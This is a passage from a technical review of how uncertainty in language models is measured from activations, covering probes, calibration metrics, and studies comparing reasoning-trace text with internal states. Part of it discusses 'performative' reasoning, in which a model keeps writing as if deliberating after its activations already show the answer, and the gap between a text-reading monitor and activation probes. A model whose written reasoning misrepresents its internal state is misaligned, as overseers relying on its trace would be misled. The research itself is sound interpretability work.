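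A first-order system, which judges an answer only by the signal that selected it, could still flag its most likely answer as probably wrong if that answer had a probability of only 0.3. Kumaran and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that such a system could not detect its own errors because the signal always favours the selected answer. Their data are better evidence that Gemma is not a first-order system. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the token probabilities did not predict which ones it would reject (an AUROC of 0.481), while its stated confidence did (0.737).

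### Before and during a reasoning trace

Most of these experiments leave out reasoning traces, the subject of Kim and colleagues' theory. The study of ratings included one reasoning model, Magistral Small from Mistral AI. Restoring or swapping the line-break activation after its final answer again affected its ratings. Replacing the activation with an average had no effect, probably because the end of the trace contained similar information. Probes found increasing information about the eventual rating over the course of the trace, with the most at its last token. However, traces can contain written doubts, so the activations may partly summarise what the model had already written.

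Unspoken states present before a reasoning trace starts can also influence it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. A probe on the activation just before the first token of reasoning predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The choice may be partly easy to predict because the prompt often shows whether a suitable tool is available.

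When the researchers steered the models towards or away from a tool call, the strongest settings reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it wrote "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song" and set the volume to 100. So a doubt word can appear when a model justifies a choice that steering pushed it towards.

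The reversals show that changing a model's activations can change both its reasoning and its action without any change to the prompt. However, the direction that Esakkiraja and colleagues added represented a decision, not uncertainty. They also kept adding it while the model wrote, so the reversals don't show that an activation before the trace is enough to determine the outcome.

### What remains of the claim

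Unspoken uncertainty can affect a model's output, so the claim that it is inert is wrong if taken literally. Gemma's confidence in a short answer affects its later output through its activations, though the text expresses no doubt. The absence of doubt words in a trace therefore doesn't show that uncertainty had no effect on it.

Kim and colleagues also make the more cautious claim that the influence of latent uncertainty on later reasoning "is limited", which fits the evidence much better. An assessment that forms in the late layers can't reach the early ones unless the model writes something. Models also sometimes fail to use information they have until a word prompts them to. For example, DeepSeek-V3 corrected far more of its errors after researchers added "Wait".

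Researchers don't yet know how much unspoken uncertainty influences a model during long reasoning. The prompts in the rating and error-detection experiments asked the model to evaluate its answer, and those in the abstention experiments told it to be careful. A model halfway through a proof has no such instruction, and it may have to retain an assessment over thousands of tokens. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models use the same signal to decide when to backtrack, but they have not tested this hypothesis.

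A direct test would adapt the swap experiment to reasoning traces. Researchers could take the activation at the end of a step the model treats as unreliable and insert it at the end of a step it treats as sound. They would run the test with doubt words allowed and again with them banned, watching for substitutes such as "hold on". If the model still rechecked the step or changed its method without expressing doubt, unspoken uncertainty would be guiding its reasoning. If it did so only when it could write the doubt down, Kim and colleagues would be right about reasoning, even though they are wrong about short answers.

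## How is uncertainty measured from activations, and how far can the result be trusted?

A probe turns an activation into an uncertainty score with very little computation, and on questions similar to those it was trained on, the score often ranks errors better than semantic entropy does. The probe can fail on new kinds of task, and it may measure how hard a question is instead of how sure the model is. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

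### A linear probe

The most common probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and training gave the weights $\theta = (1.5, -1)$ and the constant $b = -0.5$. An answer with the activation $(2, 1)$ gets a total of $3 - 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so the estimated chance that it is right is $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$. An answer with $(0.5, 1.5)$ gets a total of $-1.25$ and an estimated chance of 0.22. A third answer, with $(3, 2.5)$, gets the same total as the first, 1.5, despite its different activation. The step from $(2, 1)$ to $(3, 2.5)$ is at right angles to $\theta$, and changes in such a direction don't affect the probe's estimate.

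To find the weights, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, label each of $N$ answers $y = +1$ if it is right and $-1$ if it is wrong, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(\theta \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first answer above adds 0.20 to the sum if it is right and 1.70 if it is wrong. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 weights, could fit almost any labels, even random ones, when there are fewer training answers than weights.

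The choice of token also affects what the probe can measure. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, train some probes on the activation at the end of the question and others on the one at the end of the answer. Only the later activation can contain information about the particular answer the model gave.

### What the labels mean

The same formula works with other labels, but its output then means something else. In these invented cases, the lighthouse at Carrow Point was first lit in 1847.

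| What the model does | Correct? | Semantic entropy | Eventual answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1874, but other samples differ | No | 0.90 | 1874 | 90% |
| Always answers 1874, from a misprint | No | 0 | 1874 | 95% |
| Always says it doesn't know | No | 0 | None | 5% |
| Always answers 1847 | Yes | 0 | 1847 | 60% |

A probe that perfectly predicted one column would predict the others poorly. Training a probe on correctness requires an answer key, and the probe learns to use anything in the activation that predicts errors. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) uses a graded label, the model's share of right answers across 50 attempts at the same question.

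Hager and colleagues describe a method from Kossen and colleagues that trains a probe to predict semantic entropy, or how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, from one activation. Training requires no answer key, and the probe takes little compute to run. But it learns to treat a misprint or refusal that the model consistently repeats as certain, just as semantic entropy does.

A probe that predicts the model's eventual answer has one output for each possible answer. If it gives 1874 a probability of 0.99 before the model has written the year, the model has probably settled on 1874, but the probability doesn't measure whether 1874 is correct. Esakkiraja and colleagues used this kind of probe for tool calls.

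A probe can also predict the confidence that a model will state. For Qwen2.5-7B, Miao and Ungar's probes explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions, but only up to 55% of the variance in accuracy.

The difference also shows up in calibration. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

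$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a correctness probe with a forecasting model's stated probabilities. Their AUROCs were almost identical (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time. However, the probe was trained on forecasts marked right or wrong, which were not used to adjust the stated probabilities. Adjusting them on the same forecasts might remove much of the gap in ECE.

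*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes were also better than stated confidence at ranking, with an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher in recall and logical reasoning and a smaller gain in mathematics. Probes were generally better calibrated when they used activations from after the solution rather than before it.

### Pooling over many tokens

A reasoning trace has thousands of activations, and a linear probe reads one. An attention probe reads all of them and learns which ones to emphasise. It compares a learned vector $q$ with each activation, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and applies a linear probe to the weighted average:

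$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad p = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_i a_i h_i + b\Big)$$

Suppose three tokens have $q \cdot h_i$ of 0, 0 and 3, and a linear probe gives them totals of −1, −1 and 2. The plain average of the totals is 0, which gives a probability of 0.5. With attention weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, the weighted total is 1.73, which gives a probability of 0.85. One informative token can therefore determine the result even in a long trace.

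This also makes the result harder to interpret. An activation usually encodes which token it belongs to, so an attention probe could learn to detect "wait" and "maybe". It would then be counting doubt words, which takes less compute to do directly from the text. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone shows how much of its score depends on activations.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a small transformer that reads one activation per reasoning step and updates its estimate of correctness each time. This probe detected near misses more often than failures that the paper attributes to gaps in the model's capability. That weakness matters because users most need a warning when a problem is beyond the model.

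### Sparse features

A linear probe finds a direction but doesn't explain what the direction stands for. Sparse features are an attempt to make activations readable before anyone trains a probe. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose, converts each activation into a much longer list $f$ and then rebuilds the activation from it:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2 f + b_2$$

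ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, so the network has to rebuild the activation accurately while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Researchers look at the texts that make an entry large and try to name what those texts have in common. Mazzaccara and colleagues' transcoders use the same idea to break down a layer's computation.

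With this method, a researcher can check a supposed doubt feature by reading the texts that activate it, and would notice if it were active mainly on rare place names. But the feature's name is still an interpretation, and the part of the activation that the network fails to rebuild may contain something important.

The approach relies on the assumption that models encode high-level properties roughly as directions. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, use this assumption to derive an uncertainty score. They compare the model's next-token distribution $P$ with that of an ideal model, $P^*$, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

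$$-\sum_y P^*(y) \ln P(y) = H(P^*) + \text{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P)$$

The entropy $H(P^*)$ is the uncertainty that even the ideal model would have, and the KL term comes from the real model's shortcomings. Bakman and colleagues approximate the ideal model as the real model given a perfect prompt, and prove that the KL term is at most $2\lVert W \rVert \lVert h^* - h \rVert$. Here $h^*$ and $h$ are the final activations with the perfect prompt and the actual prompt, and $W$ is the matrix that turns activations into token scores.

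Nobody can compute $h^*$, so the method uses a guess about which features separate the two models when a question comes with a passage to read: reliance on the passage, comprehension of it, and honesty. It finds a direction for each feature from a few labelled examples and combines the three readings into a score. The score beat trained baselines by up to 13 points on a measure of ranking, and it held up better than a standard correctness probe on new datasets. The derivation gives the score limited support, because the bound is only an upper limit, so a large gap between activations can occur with a small KL term, and because the choice of features is a matter of judgement.

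Sparse features are different from sparse *probes*, which keep the original activation and give most of its numbers a weight of zero.

### How much a probe adds

In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) tested four models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. For each layer, they used regressions to predict the change in each number of the activation from the layer before. They trained one set of regressions on questions the model answered correctly and another on questions it got wrong. For a new question, they computed how much more probable the observed changes were under the first set than under the second, then combined these ratios into one score with a sparse regression. They trained on about 100,000 questions and tested on about 14,000.

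The TriviaQA experiment used a simpler sparse probe on activations recorded while the model answered a question and then judged its own answer. The table gives AUROCs.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: probability of the chosen option | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| MMLU: probe on activations | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
| MMLU: best score from the regressions | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.796 | 0.770 |
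| TriviaQA: P(True) | 0.771 | 0.744 | 0.815 | 0.827 |
| TriviaQA: semantic entropy | 0.829 | 0.791 | 0.835 | 0.813 |
| TriviaQA: probe | 0.877 | 0.896 | 0.884 | 0.871 |

The elaborate regressions improved on a plain probe by less than 0.001. On MMLU, the probe did much better than the option's probability for Qwen3-8B, whose probabilities were unusually poor, and somewhat better for SmolLM3-3B. It made very little difference for the other two models. The gains on TriviaQA were larger, but the probe was trained on marked answers, which P(True) and semantic entropy don't use.

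A comparison is fairer if the simple signal is also fitted to marked answers. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) did this when predicting which physics problems would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. A probe's AUROC was only 0.033 higher than a fitted entropy score's (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141).

### New kinds of task

Dakhmouche and colleagues trained and tested their MMLU scores on multiple-choice questions, so their results can't show whether a probe works elsewhere. Azizian and colleagues trained a separate correctness probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. The datasets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred fairly well among the sets of factual questions, but in most other combinations the transferred probe did much worse than one trained on the target dataset.

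The probes' weights also pointed in different directions, with most pairs having a cosine similarity below 0.5. Pairs with more similar weights transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of their selected numbers.

"Orthogonal" is too strong here. A cosine just below 0.5 is an angle of just over 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Many of the pairs could therefore share some information. The sparse probes also exaggerate the difference, because when several numbers contain the same information, a sparse probe tends to pick one of them largely arbitrarily.

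Azizian and colleagues ran more informative tests with several datasets. A probe trained on six datasets did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes also did clearly worse, as did a larger network with 16 specialised parts. But a single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. One direction can apparently work fairly well for all these tasks, but it is hard to find without examples from the target task.

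*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found some directions that separate true from false in every domain tested and others that do so in only one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), one probe trained on arithmetic statements reached an AUROC of 0.96 on factual ones, while another transferred well only when the prompt asked the model to assess truth. Probes did not transfer to harder tasks, whether or not the prompt asked for this assessment.

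Making the threshold stricter is a poor remedy when a probe doesn't transfer well to new datasets. Azizian and colleagues wanted to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen dataset. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in a fifth of cases. The most cautious method they tried reduced the average to 9%, but accepted only 24% of the right answers.

### Difficulty instead of doubt

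A correctness probe can score well by recognising hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones, and a probe detects only whether a question is easy or hard. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the right one comes from the easy group and the wrong one from the hard group 65.6% of the time, and both come from the same group 31.3% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.81, although the probe can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group.

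Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for models that run the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, activations from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong attempts at the same question. These activations therefore contained information beyond difficulty that the usual test across questions would not have shown.

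*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) looked at programming problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others. A probe of the activations reached 0.842 for one model and 0.677 for another, while the best confidence scores from the models' output probabilities reached 0.838 and 0.703. Reading the activations therefore added almost nothing, though the first comparison had only 19 problems.

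### Training a probe on easy questions

Training a probe requires examples of wrong answers, and strong models make few mistakes on many existing datasets. Hager and colleagues tried to create mistakes by impairing copies of three models, using 1,000 easy questions on which all three originals scored above 90%. They impaired the copies either with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention layers, or with unlearning, which trains the model to do worse on chosen examples. They then trained probes on the impaired copies' activations and applied them to the original models on two sets of hard science questions.

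The table gives plain averages over twelve combinations of model, dataset and probe position. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

| Probe trained on | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Copy with dropout | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Copy after unlearning | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

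Dropout greatly improved calibration but not ranking, as the AUROC rose in six of the twelve cases and fell in the other six. The probes probably learned from the impaired copies to give lower estimates in general, rather than to recognise doubt. On an easy test set, where lower estimates are a mistake, dropout made the ECE worse in five of six cases.

Always predicting a model's overall accuracy $p$ gives a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, and even the best probe beat that score in only two of six combinations of model and dataset. Nobody would know $p$ in advance, so this constant prediction isn't a real alternative, but the comparison shows how little information these probes gave about individual questions. Hager and colleagues interpret the better calibration as a sign that artificial uncertainty resembles real uncertainty, but better ranking would have been much stronger evidence.

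### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise which word has which. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

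A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, even though it is nearly identical to the linear probe's.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task with random tags always gives "love" the same tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real text, so the task rewards pure memorising and hardly resembles language. Random word labels wouldn't help check an uncertainty probe either, because they don't test whether it relies on topic or difficulty, which are the shortcuts to worry about.

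*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a reasoning trace will help a model answer correctly. A probe could do this by relying on the activation's position in the trace, so one control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels had higher AUROCs than those trained on the shuffled labels. The gap averaged 0.26 in the Qwen model tested and 0.28 in the Llama one. A researcher studying uncertainty could similarly shuffle the labels among questions of the same topic and difficulty.

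Even a selective probe shows only that information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) trained a probe for problem difficulty and steered the model's activations. The steering changed the probe's output but not the length of the model's reasoning, so the study found no sign that the model used this information to set that length. Kumaran and colleagues' study of confidence ratings also found positions where confidence could be decoded but steering had no effect.

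### When activations represent uncertainty

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what makes an internal state represent something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns their answers into three criteria for language models and gives a test for each.

- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property. A probe that succeeds on new inputs is enough to show this.
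- *Use.* The model uses the information for its task. The test is to remove the information while leaving other properties alone, and to check that the output gets worse in a way that fits. If a model represents a subject as singular, removing this should leave it torn between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would not count.
- *Misrepresentation.* The activation can be wrong. Suppose a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Moving the activation towards "noun" should then make it accept the sentence.

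An uncertainty probe with a high AUROC meets only the first criterion. To test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, a researcher would remove that information from the activations while preserving the topic and content of the answer. If the model uses it, its confidence ratings should then stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and its decisions to abstain should become less selective. Many steering experiments measure only whether ratings fall overall, which is not enough to show use. For example, the hedging direction from Ji and colleagues changes the model's wording, but there is no evidence that it changes the model's uncertainty estimate.

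Kumaran and colleagues came closer to meeting Harding's test by swapping line-break activations between questions, because the ratings moved towards those of the question that supplied the activation. But a swap replaces the whole activation, including any information about the question's topic and answer, which the test requires to stay the same. Nobody can check every other property, but a researcher can train probes for the ones most likely to change and check that the probes' outputs stay nearly the same.

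Correctness is a problematic training label under the third criterion. Training penalises a correctness probe for reporting high confidence when the model is sure of a misprint, and rewards it for using any other clue that the answer is false, such as an obscure subject. The probe may therefore resemble the model's own assessment less as it gets better at predicting errors. Training the probe on the model's behaviour, such as whether it abstains, avoids this problem and leaves correctness available as a separate check.

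*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects misrepresentation as one of these criteria and objects to tying representation to a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs and adds two others, coherence and uniformity. The transfer failures are relevant to uniformity, because a model with a different direction for each task may have several local measures of reliability but no general one.

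### Accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar argue that models contain good information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

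Two probes can have a small cosine and still measure related things. Suppose the two numbers in the earlier toy activation rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If one probe reads only the first number and another reads only the second, their weights are at right angles, but their outputs correlate at 0.9. Comparing the probes' outputs on the same questions is a more direct check. Miao and Ungar's two probes also learned from different prompts, one asking for an answer and the other only for a rating. When they used average differences between high and low cases under the rating prompt, the two directions had a cosine of up to 0.26, which is far above chance for vectors of this size.

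When Miao and Ungar asked the model for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect". But they asked for the rating first and took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had started reasoning. The reversal could therefore reflect the instruction to solve the problem, but not the reasoning itself.

They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the model until its average rating matched. The ECE on mathematics problems fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. This shows that the rating is easy to control and that the probe provides a good target, but not that the model had assessed its own answer. The probe reads the activation before the model answers and is trained on average accuracy on each question,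 so it measures how difficult the question is for this model.

### A circuit for overconfidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence ratings for wrong answers. They used 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. To get a measure they could trace through the network, the researchers subtracted the average score the model gave to low ratings, such as 10, from the average score it gave to high ones, such as 90.

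They then replaced the model's wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and kept the cases in which confidence fell sharply. To find which connections caused the difference, they estimated how much each connection's change between the two prompts affected the measure. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections reproduced most of the effect. Removing the corresponding connections in either model reduced the measure by 74% to 79%. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same across datasets.

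A control experiment with other substitutes is the most revealing. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", but the correct answer was "politician".

| Substitute for the model's answer | Example | Average change in the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
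| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by similar amounts whether the substitute was right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. They see this as a mismatch between the model's stated confidence and its factual uncertainty.

Only the first conclusion follows from the data. In all these cases the model had given a wrong answer. If it internally treated "architect" as the most reliable answer, a circuit that faithfully reported this estimate would also produce lower ratings for "politician" and "priest". The ratings could therefore reflect the model's hidden uncertainty even if they don't track the truth.

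The improvements in calibration aren't conclusive either. Replacing the activations of ten components with fixed averages reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.018. Moderate steering reduced it only to 0.063 but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161. The replacement probably made the ratings more uniform, which can lower ECE. A model that gave every answer the same rating, equal to its overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero. Platt scaling, a simple correction fitted to the stated ratings, reduced the ECE to 0.008 without changing the activations.

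A better test would keep the model's own answers and compare those it gives in ten samples out of ten with those it gives in four. If the circuit's output rose with how often the model gave an answer, among wrong answers as well as right ones, the circuit would be passing on some of the model's uncertainty. If the output was equally high for the ten-sample and four-sample answers, the circuit would be adding confidence regardless of how often the model gave the answer.

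## Do words and activations agree when both are measured on the same text?

Words and activations roughly agree about which responses are uncertain, but they don't reliably agree about which steps within a response are. Two large reasoning models reconsidered about twice as often per step in responses where a probe measured lower confidence in their answer. Tests for the same link from one step to the next gave results that varied with the model, the questions and the number of steps compared. The best evidence of a direct connection is that steering models along a confidence direction changed how likely they were to write "wait" or "but" after proposing an answer.

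### Reading the answer before the text shows it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At successive points in each reasoning trace, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

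- An attention probe read the activations so far and gave a probability for each option.
- Forced answering cut the trace off and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

The probe had to read many tokens to predict the answer accurately. In R1's MMLU traces, its accuracy averaged 88.0% over all positions, compared with 31.9% for a linear probe on a single activation and 28.2%, about chance, for an attention probe trained on random labels. Information about the answer therefore seems to be present only at particular tokens.

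On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared the rates by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and averaging the difference in slope. A value near zero means the text and the activations became informative at about the same rate.

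| | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS. The measure also does not count a constant lead, so a probe that stayed ten points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero.

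Boppana and colleagues call a trace "performative" when the model continues to write as if it were deliberating although a probe can already read the answer from its activations. In one example, R1 was asked to explain the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option over 90% before the reasoning began, and this barely changed while the model went through all four options three times. In another example, about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe reached 90% for the answer that fits Python 2. At step 38 the text brought up the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

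The monitor's instructions probably exaggerate the gap. The monitor was not allowed to solve the question and had to reply "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option, so it was supposed to abstain even if a trace listed every fact pointing to option B without endorsing B. The comparison is therefore between predictions from the activations and the option openly favoured in the text, not everything that could be inferred from the text. A text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe would be a fairer baseline.

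Reasoning that comes after an early prediction can still be useful, because a likely answer may need checking. On MMLU, though, it added little accuracy. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

### What an answer probe may be reading

A probe for the final answer can also respond to an option the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on invented logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the activation just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in traces that had not yet named the right one. A probe trained to predict the next candidate named was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. A probe trained to predict the final answer from the same activations was right 22.1% of the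 time, against 18.6% by chance.

The result reversed in a setting closer to *Reasoning Theater*, with MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B, and an attention probe that read the whole trace so far. The probe's accuracy was 62.8 percentage points above a simple baseline for the model's final answer, compared with 23.0 points for the next option mentioned. Before the model had referred to any option by letter, the probe's accuracy for the final answer was already 40.2 points above baseline. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

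On MMLU, an attention probe probably reads the option the model will choose, as Boppana and colleagues assume. Han and colleagues changed the model, task, positions and probe together, so they can't tell which change reversed the result. Their results on puzzles are still a reason for caution in research on doubt, because a probe that fires just before "wait" may only be detecting that the model is about to write "wait".

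### Turns in the reasoning

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini label the steps (paragraphs of the trace) where a model reconsidered, had a new insight or backtracked. They then separated out the MMLU responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, which were 215 of R1's 522 responses and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514. The table shows the number of reconsiderations, insights and backtracks per step.

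| | R1, steady high confidence | R1, other responses | GPT-OSS, steady high confidence | GPT-OSS, other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| New insight | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All turns | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The less confident responses had about twice as many turns per step, so longer traces can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the text and the activations share some information about uncertainty. But GPT-OSS made more turns per step when it was steadily confident than R1 did when it wasn't, so the same rate indicates different levels of confidence in different models.

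The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence, which the data don't support. Overall, R1 had 0.038 turns per step and GPT-OSS had 0.089. Combined with the rates in the table, these imply that responses with steady high confidence contained about 15% of R1's turns and 10% of GPT-OSS's, and roughly 28% and 16% of their steps. The other responses didn't necessarily have large shifts either, since that group includes any response in which the probe stayed at, say, 70% throughout.

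### The right questions but the wrong steps

If doubt in the text reflects a change inside the model, turns should cluster around changes in the probe's confidence. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the top option's probability from one step to the next, and looked for turns within ten steps. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one on MMLU, but they found no such pattern on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts on MMLU, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, but on GPQA turns were less common after shifts. The two models also gave different results when the researchers tested whether shifts followed turns.

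The results changed substantially with the window size and the threshold for a shift, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local pattern. Some dependence on window size is unavoidable. If turns were scattered at random at a rate of 0.045 per step, a ten-step window would contain at least one turn 37% of the time, and a hundred-step window 99% of the time. With long windows, almost every shift would therefore have a turn nearby, whether or not the two were connected.

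Even the positive result for R1 on MMLU partly reflects differences between responses. In a response with steady high confidence, the top probability stays between 90% and 100%, so a 20-point shift is impossible and all the steps go into the group without shifts. These responses have fewer turns anyway.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. A model answers ten easy and ten hard questions about lighthouses, taking 20 steps on each. On each hard question, it is internally uncertain at three steps and writes "wait" at four steps chosen at random. On each easy question, it is never uncertain and writes "wait" once.

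| | Steps with "wait" | Of these, uncertain | Steps without "wait" | Of these, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard traces | 40 | 6 (15%) | 160 | 24 (15%) |
| Easy traces | 10 | 0 | 190 | 0 |
| All traces | 50 | 6 (12%) | 350 | 24 (7%) |

Counting "wait" separates the hard questions from the easy ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But within a hard trace, a step with "wait" is no more likely to be uncertain than any other step. When all 400 steps are pooled, uncertainty is 1.75 times as common at steps with "wait", which could wrongly suggest that the word marks uncertain steps. Comparing steps only within the same trace avoids this error.

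Real traces are unlikely to be this extreme, since models write "wait" more often after a planted error than after correct reasoning. But *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that doubt markers are about as common after a model settles on its answer as before.

### The activations just before "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues started from the word and looked for its causes in the activations. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models with one shared set of features. The other model was the base version without reasoning training. For each of the 32,768 features, they estimated how much it contributed to the probability of "wait" at the token just before the word:

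$$m_j = M - M(f_j \leftarrow 0)$$

Here $M$ is the combined probability of all spellings of "wait", and $M(f_j \leftarrow 0)$ is that probability after switching feature $j$ off. Computing this exactly would require running the model separately for every feature and text, so they averaged a linear approximation over 620 traces. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

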